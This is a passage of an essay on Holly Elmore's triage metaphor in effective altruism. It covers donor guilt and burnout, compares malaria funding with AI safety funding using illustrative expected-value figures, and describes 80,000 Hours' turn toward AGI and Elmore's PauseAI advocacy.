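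Elmore reminds people of a cost and also names an alternative, treating tropical diseases. Schubert and Caviola report that telling donors how much charities differ makes them more inclined to choose effective ones, though by less than one might expect. This finding supports her conclusion better than the DVD study does, and it suggests that readers need to know both that they are choosing and where their money would do more good.

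### Guilt and exhaustion

The essay's title describes triage as constant, with no time off. This could make readers prone to scrupulosity (persistent, excessive worry about whether they are acting morally) feel guilty about every small purchase. Elmore's explicit request is mild, but she doesn't indicate when someone has done enough. Her remark about selfish consciences could make matters worse, because a scrupulous reader might then feel guilty about feeling guilty.

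Julia Wise, who has written for years about living as an effective altruist, offers one way out in *You have more than one goal, and that's fine*, another winner in the First Decade Review. She thinks cost-effectiveness is a useful tool, but "not everything you do is in the 'effectiveness' bucket." Looking back on the post, she said she wanted people to enjoy the resources they put towards themselves and their friends, to put significant resources towards improving the world, and not to confuse the two. In her view, people don't have to defend buying a friend dinner, for example, as an efficient way of doing good.

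Wise can accept that the dinner has an opportunity cost and still deny that people must justify each use of their money by comparing it with the best alternative. A strict reader of Elmore could answer that deciding how much to put in each bucket is itself triage, and that putting less in the bucket for oneself would save more lives. To resist that, Wise needs to claim that morality permits people to do less than the best, and nothing in the triage metaphor supports that claim.

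Nate Soares, who works on AI safety, discusses the gap between feelings and numbers in *On Caring*, which the handbook lists under "scope sensitivity". He describes an internal "care-o-meter" that works for about 150 people but can't register billions, though people can still act on the numbers without feelings to match. In his oil spill example, if saving one bird is worth at least three minutes of his time, then saving thousands is worth months, even though he can't feel thousands of times as much concern.

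Soares makes a similar point to Elmore's without the shame. Nobody's "care-o-meter" goes high enough, so failing to feel the suffering of strangers isn't a personal fault. But the arithmetic could be as oppressive as Elmore's essay, because there are always more birds to wash. Soares therefore separates what something is worth from what a person should do about it. He may be right not to spend months washing birds, even if they are worth that much of his time.

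Exhaustion is a practical problem as well as a moral one. Schubert and Caviola warn that working all the time can look effective but risks burnout, which would make people less able to help. Their argument gives committed altruists a reason to rest, but on its own it justifies only the rest that makes them more useful.

A senior member of staff at an effective altruism organisation went further after a year of severe anxiety and depression, which the writer attributed mainly to stress at work. The writer describes the trap of having impossible goals and believing it is unacceptable to miss them. An extra hour of work still leaves an endless list of good things to do. The writer chose a few realistic priorities, decided openly what would not get done, and booked yoga, salsa and rugby for the evenings. The writer insists that wellbeing matters for its own sake, whether or not it makes anyone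 more productive.

The same post repeats Elmore's phrase that everyone is always in triage to explain why working under this kind of pressure is normal in the movement. But triage also supports the writer's advice. A nurse who sorts patients properly has to leave some of them waiting, and isn't to blame for the shortage. Elmore's "great shame" applies only to deaths that could have been prevented despite the shortage. She doesn't say whether a person's own tiredness, or wish for an evening off, counts as part of the shortage.

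## What does the essay imply for ranking causes such as AI safety?

Elmore doesn't mention AI in the essay. Her examples are poverty and neglected tropical diseases, and she compares charity with shopping but doesn't compare charitable causes with each other. But if people ration with every decision, they also ration when they choose between malaria nets and AI safety research. Effective altruists call this cause prioritisation, which means comparing whole problems to decide where more resources would do the most good.

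### More patients in the same hospital

Julian (2022) extended Elmore's triage metaphor to other causes in *We are still in triage*. Julian writes that effective altruists in 2016 had to choose between buying a malaria net, sending money to a single mother in poverty and giving children vitamin A. By 2022, according to the post, many of them also wanted to help animals on factory farms and in the wild, everyone at risk from a global catastrophe, and people not yet born. In Julian's version of the metaphor, the hospital is now on fire, sick animals wander the halls, and trillions of future people are lining up at the door.

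Some critics say that effective altruists who worry about misaligned AI must have stopped caring about the poor. Julian replies that the same wish to reduce suffering led them to both concerns, and that critics need to show why animals and future people don't deserve moral consideration. But a donor who moves money from sick children to these groups also has to justify that choice, which requires deciding how much the groups count as well as whether they count at all.

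One commenter accepted part of Julian's list, giving farm animals, whales and squid a moral status comparable to that of humans, but excluded people in the far future because they might never exist. This doubt matters most for extinction risks. If nobody prevents the catastrophe, those future people will never be born, so no one will be left waiting for help as LeBrun was. Some philosophers think losing all those possible lives would still be a terrible loss, while others think a person who never exists hasn't lost anything. Elmore's principle that people matter whether or not anyone has met them doesn't settle this, because it concerns people who are already alive.

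### Why causes are harder to compare than patients

Kadilak had one supply of oxygen, and he could judge every use of it by whether patients survived. Causes have no common measure like survival. One charity prevents the deaths of children, another gets hens out of cages, and a third tries to make a disaster slightly less likely. To rank them, a donor has to decide how many hens' suffering is as bad as one child's death, and can't settle that by measuring anything.

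Funders agree much more closely when they compare similar things. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder of effective altruist causes, checked its estimates for a set of global health grants against those of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In 2025, its estimates were on average only 11% higher.

The probabilities are also much less certain than in medical triage. A nurse who has seen many patients with heart failure can estimate what oxygen will do for the next one. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, so people have to estimate how likely one is from arguments and trends, then guess how much a donation would change the odds.

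### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

To make the comparison more systematic, effective altruists often break it into three factors. Scale is how much good it would do to solve a given share of the problem. Tractability is how much of the problem people would solve by increasing the resources devoted to it by a given percentage. Neglectedness is how large a percentage increase one more dollar represents, which is greater when little money is going to the problem already. Multiplied together, they give the good done per extra dollar:

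(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollars)

The middle terms cancel, leaving good done divided by extra dollars. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disease kills 100,000 people a year and that governments and charities spend $250 million a year on it. Solving 1% of the problem saves 1,000 lives. Suppose also that increasing spending by 1% solves another 0.5% of the problem. An extra $1 million increases spending by 0.4%, so it saves 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 200 lives. If spending were already $2.5 billion and the other factors stayed the same, it would save only 20.

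A donor who looks only at scale makes the same mistake as a surgeon who always treats the sickest patient first, because extra money may barely affect the largest problem. Neglectedness can mislead too, since a problem may attract little money because nobody knows how to solve it. In that case tractability is close to zero, and so is the product of the three factors.

### An example with malaria and AI

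Our World in Data's *Many of us can save a child’s life* reports that GiveWell has found four charities that can save a child's life for about $5,000. At that price, $1 million spent on preventing malaria saves 200 lives. The same article notes that the UK is willing to spend about $1 million to save one person.

Suppose that the donor could instead spend the $1 million on AI safety, and that an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. The two donations are usually compared by expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The AI donation matches the malaria donation if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 40 million, because 8 billion divided by 40 million is 200. That reduction is only illustrative. A reduction of 1 in 4 million would save 2,000 lives in expectation, ten times as many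 as malaria prevention, while a reduction of 1 in 400 million would save 20, a tenth as many.

GiveWell's figures for malaria vary much less than that. Its *Our Top Charities* (2025) puts the average cost of saving a life in 2022 to 2024 at $5,500 with nets and $4,000 with preventive medicine. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) describes a newer $276 million grant for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which GiveWell expects to avert about 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 per death averted.

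| Malaria programme | Cost per life saved | Lives saved by $1 million | Cut in AI risk needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative figure | $5,000 | 200 | 1 in 40 million |
| Nets, 2022–2024 | $5,500 | 182 | 1 in 44 million |
| Preventive medicine, 2022–2024 | $4,000 | 250 | 1 in 32 million |
| Nets in the DRC, 2027–2029 | about $4,100 | about 243 | 1 in 33 million |

So updating the price of saving a life from malaria hardly changes the comparison, while a tenfold change in the guess about AI reverses it. GiveWell's estimates for the Congo grant are uncertain too, with the middle half running from 5.4 to 20.8 times its cost-effectiveness benchmark, nearly a fourfold range. But GiveWell can check some of its assumptions. Using a 2023–24 national survey, it found that earlier net campaigns in the country had reduced malaria and child deaths by about as much as it had predicted. It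 also tries to count only what its money changes. The grant will buy 92 million nets, but GiveWell credits it with only about 46 million extra ones, because another funder would have paid for some nets anyway.

Donors to AI safety can't run a survey like that. If no catastrophe happens, they won't know whether their money helped prevent one or whether none would have happened anyway.

A chance of 1 in 40 million is easier to judge on a larger scale. If every $1 million did as much as the last, $10 billion would cut the risk by 1 in 4,000, or 0.025 percentage points. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone might find that easy to believe, but someone who puts the chance at one in a million can't believe it, because the cut would be larger than the total risk.

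Money for AI safety could also increase the risk, for example by helping a company build powerful systems sooner. If a donation is equally likely to lower or raise the risk by 1 in 20 million, its expected value is zero, no matter how many lives are at stake.

Counting future people strengthens the case for AI safety. If the donor adds 800 billion people who could live later, reducing the risk by about 1 in 4 billion is enough to match the 200 lives. But Julian's commenter could count only people alive today and still put AI first, if the risk to them is large enough and money can reduce it.

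It is also debatable whether donors should go by expected value at all. The malaria donor will almost certainly save many children, while the AI donor is very unlikely to make any difference. Some people think it reasonable to prefer the safer choice even when the expected values are equal. Elmore doesn't discuss this, and it doesn't arise in her hospital case, because a nurse with a tank of oxygen isn't choosing between near-certain success and a chance of one in tens of millions.

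### Where attention and money have gone

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours has ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, the year of Elmore's essay, but for years it also advised people on many other causes. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it announced that it would put its new effort into AI. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The organisation thought AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade, that the risks were significant and that few people were working on them. It also saw a chance to act before laws and norms were in place.

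80,000 Hours described the change much as Elmore might, saying that people who try to do the most good face "hard choices about what not to work on". It kept its old articles online, but said it would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI and less to build the effective altruism community. It admitted that other causes would become more neglected as a result, and hoped new organisations would fill the gap. By the formula above, an extra dollar or worker in those causes then does more good than before, so a ranking can change because people act on it. 80,000 Hours still didn't think everyone should work on AI.

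How soon AGI will arrive also affects the ranking, and forecasts have moved in both directions. Until January 2026 the announcement referred to "AGI by 2030". In a footnote, the organisation now says it thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued for a much earlier date. It relied mainly on an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR thought that Anthropic, which makes Claude, was progressing about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

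Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI is now speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of that happening by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive model-based forecast. They now expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI researchers will probably become good enough in 2027 that a company would choose them over the best human researchers working without AI. They don't think companies are on track to make such systems safe, and they fear what would happen if a company used unsafe ones to build still more powerful AI, so they call for an urgent pause, or at least a slower pace.

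Short timelines make AI seem like an urgent case for triage, but malaria is urgent too, since it kills about 600,000 people a year. And if dangerous AI systems are a year away, a five-year research project will finish too late, so funding it does less good than it would on a longer timeline. The forecast therefore supports delaying those systems, as Lifland and colleagues recommend, more clearly than it supports AI safety work in general.

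Money hasn't simply followed attention. In August, Coefficient Giving (2026) announced its largest grant ever, for malaria nets. It is paying $212 million of the $276 million for the Congo campaign, and GiveWell is paying the rest. It also raised its planned 2026 giving to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, nearly twice what it had given to them over the previous decade. It called this a "one-off surge rather than a new steady state", driven largely by an expectation that donors will have more to give in future. In *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date*, GiveWell says it expects its total grantmaking for the year to approach and possibly exceed $1 billion, up from more than $400 million in 2025.

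A hospital with more oxygen can treat more patients without changing their order of priority, and a movement with more money can likewise fund more work without reordering its causes. The surge shows that a turn towards AI needn't take money from the poor while total funding is growing quickly, but it doesn't show that funders now rank malaria above AI.

Some members of the movement still object to the turn toward AI. In 2025, one who remembered the community of about 2015 wrote on the EA Forum about feeling alienated by the change. They still wanted to donate to cost-effective charities and do right by animals, but they didn't believe that AGI was near and no longer had a community to discuss the older causes with. Another member replied that the leaders had certainly changed their focus, but that spending on global health and animals might not have fallen. The 2026 grants support this reply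 for global health, and METR's estimate counts against the first member's doubts about AI progress, but neither makes up for the loss of a community.

Others complained about how 80,000 Hours had made the change. A newcomer wanted more openness and consultation before such a large change. Another reader worried that if AI progress stalled, the organisation would lose the trust it had built by advising on many causes, and suggested a separate organisation for AI. 80,000 Hours had acknowledged that its bet might not pay off.

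### Elmore's own path

Elmore worked on animal welfare before she worked on AI. In The Inside View's interview *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she says she had heard about AI safety through effective altruism for about ten years but didn't work on it until April 2023. The Future of Life Institute had just published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems, and polls soon found that 51% to 61% of Americans supported one.

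People in AI safety had long told her that the public wouldn't understand the issue and that politicians would think them crazy. The polls convinced her that this was no longer true. When others showed less interest in campaigning than she had expected, she started campaigning herself and set up PauseAI US. About 25 people came to her first protest, outside Meta's building in San Francisco, to object to the company releasing its language models for anyone to use. Her second was one of seven held around the world before the UK's AI safety summit in November 2023.

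On her Future of Life Institute profile, Elmore describes a duty to "protect sentient creatures", animals as well as people, and says she had found an approach nobody was trying. In 2023 she argued that public campaigning was cheap and could attract people who would never have done technical research, so it needn't take staff from existing work. She drew on her experience of animal advocacy, where some groups negotiate with food companies while others protest outside, and the protests give the companies a reason to negotiate. These are arguments about neglectedness and opportunity cost, but she doesn't say thinking about triage led her to AI.

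Elmore wants a global pause in AI development with no fixed end date. Some of her critics would rather pause just before AI becomes dangerous, so that researchers could first learn from more advanced systems. She told The Inside View that this is like planning to brake right before a cliff without knowing where the cliff is. She concedes that if governments limited computing power while programmers kept finding better methods, the first large system built after the pause could be a sudden and dangerous leap. She thinks the extra time would be worth that risk.

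Elmore's opinion of the effective altruism movement has worsened since she wrote the essay. She says she still identifies with its principles and came to her work at PauseAI through them, but increasingly dislikes the community and finds that it hinders that work. She thinks many effective altruists avoid protest because they prefer desk work, regardless of how much good a protest might do. She is harsher about people who join AI companies hoping to make them safer. When Joe Carlsmith, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, announced in November 2025 that he was going to Anthropic, she called him a sellout. *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic* introduces an interview in which she makes similar accusations against several well-known figures in AI safety, including the host, Shapira.

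She also keeps PauseAI separate from effective altruism so that anyone who wants a pause can join, including artists who feel that AI companies have ripped them off and people afraid of losing their jobs. Members don't have to think that AI is a more important cause than malaria.
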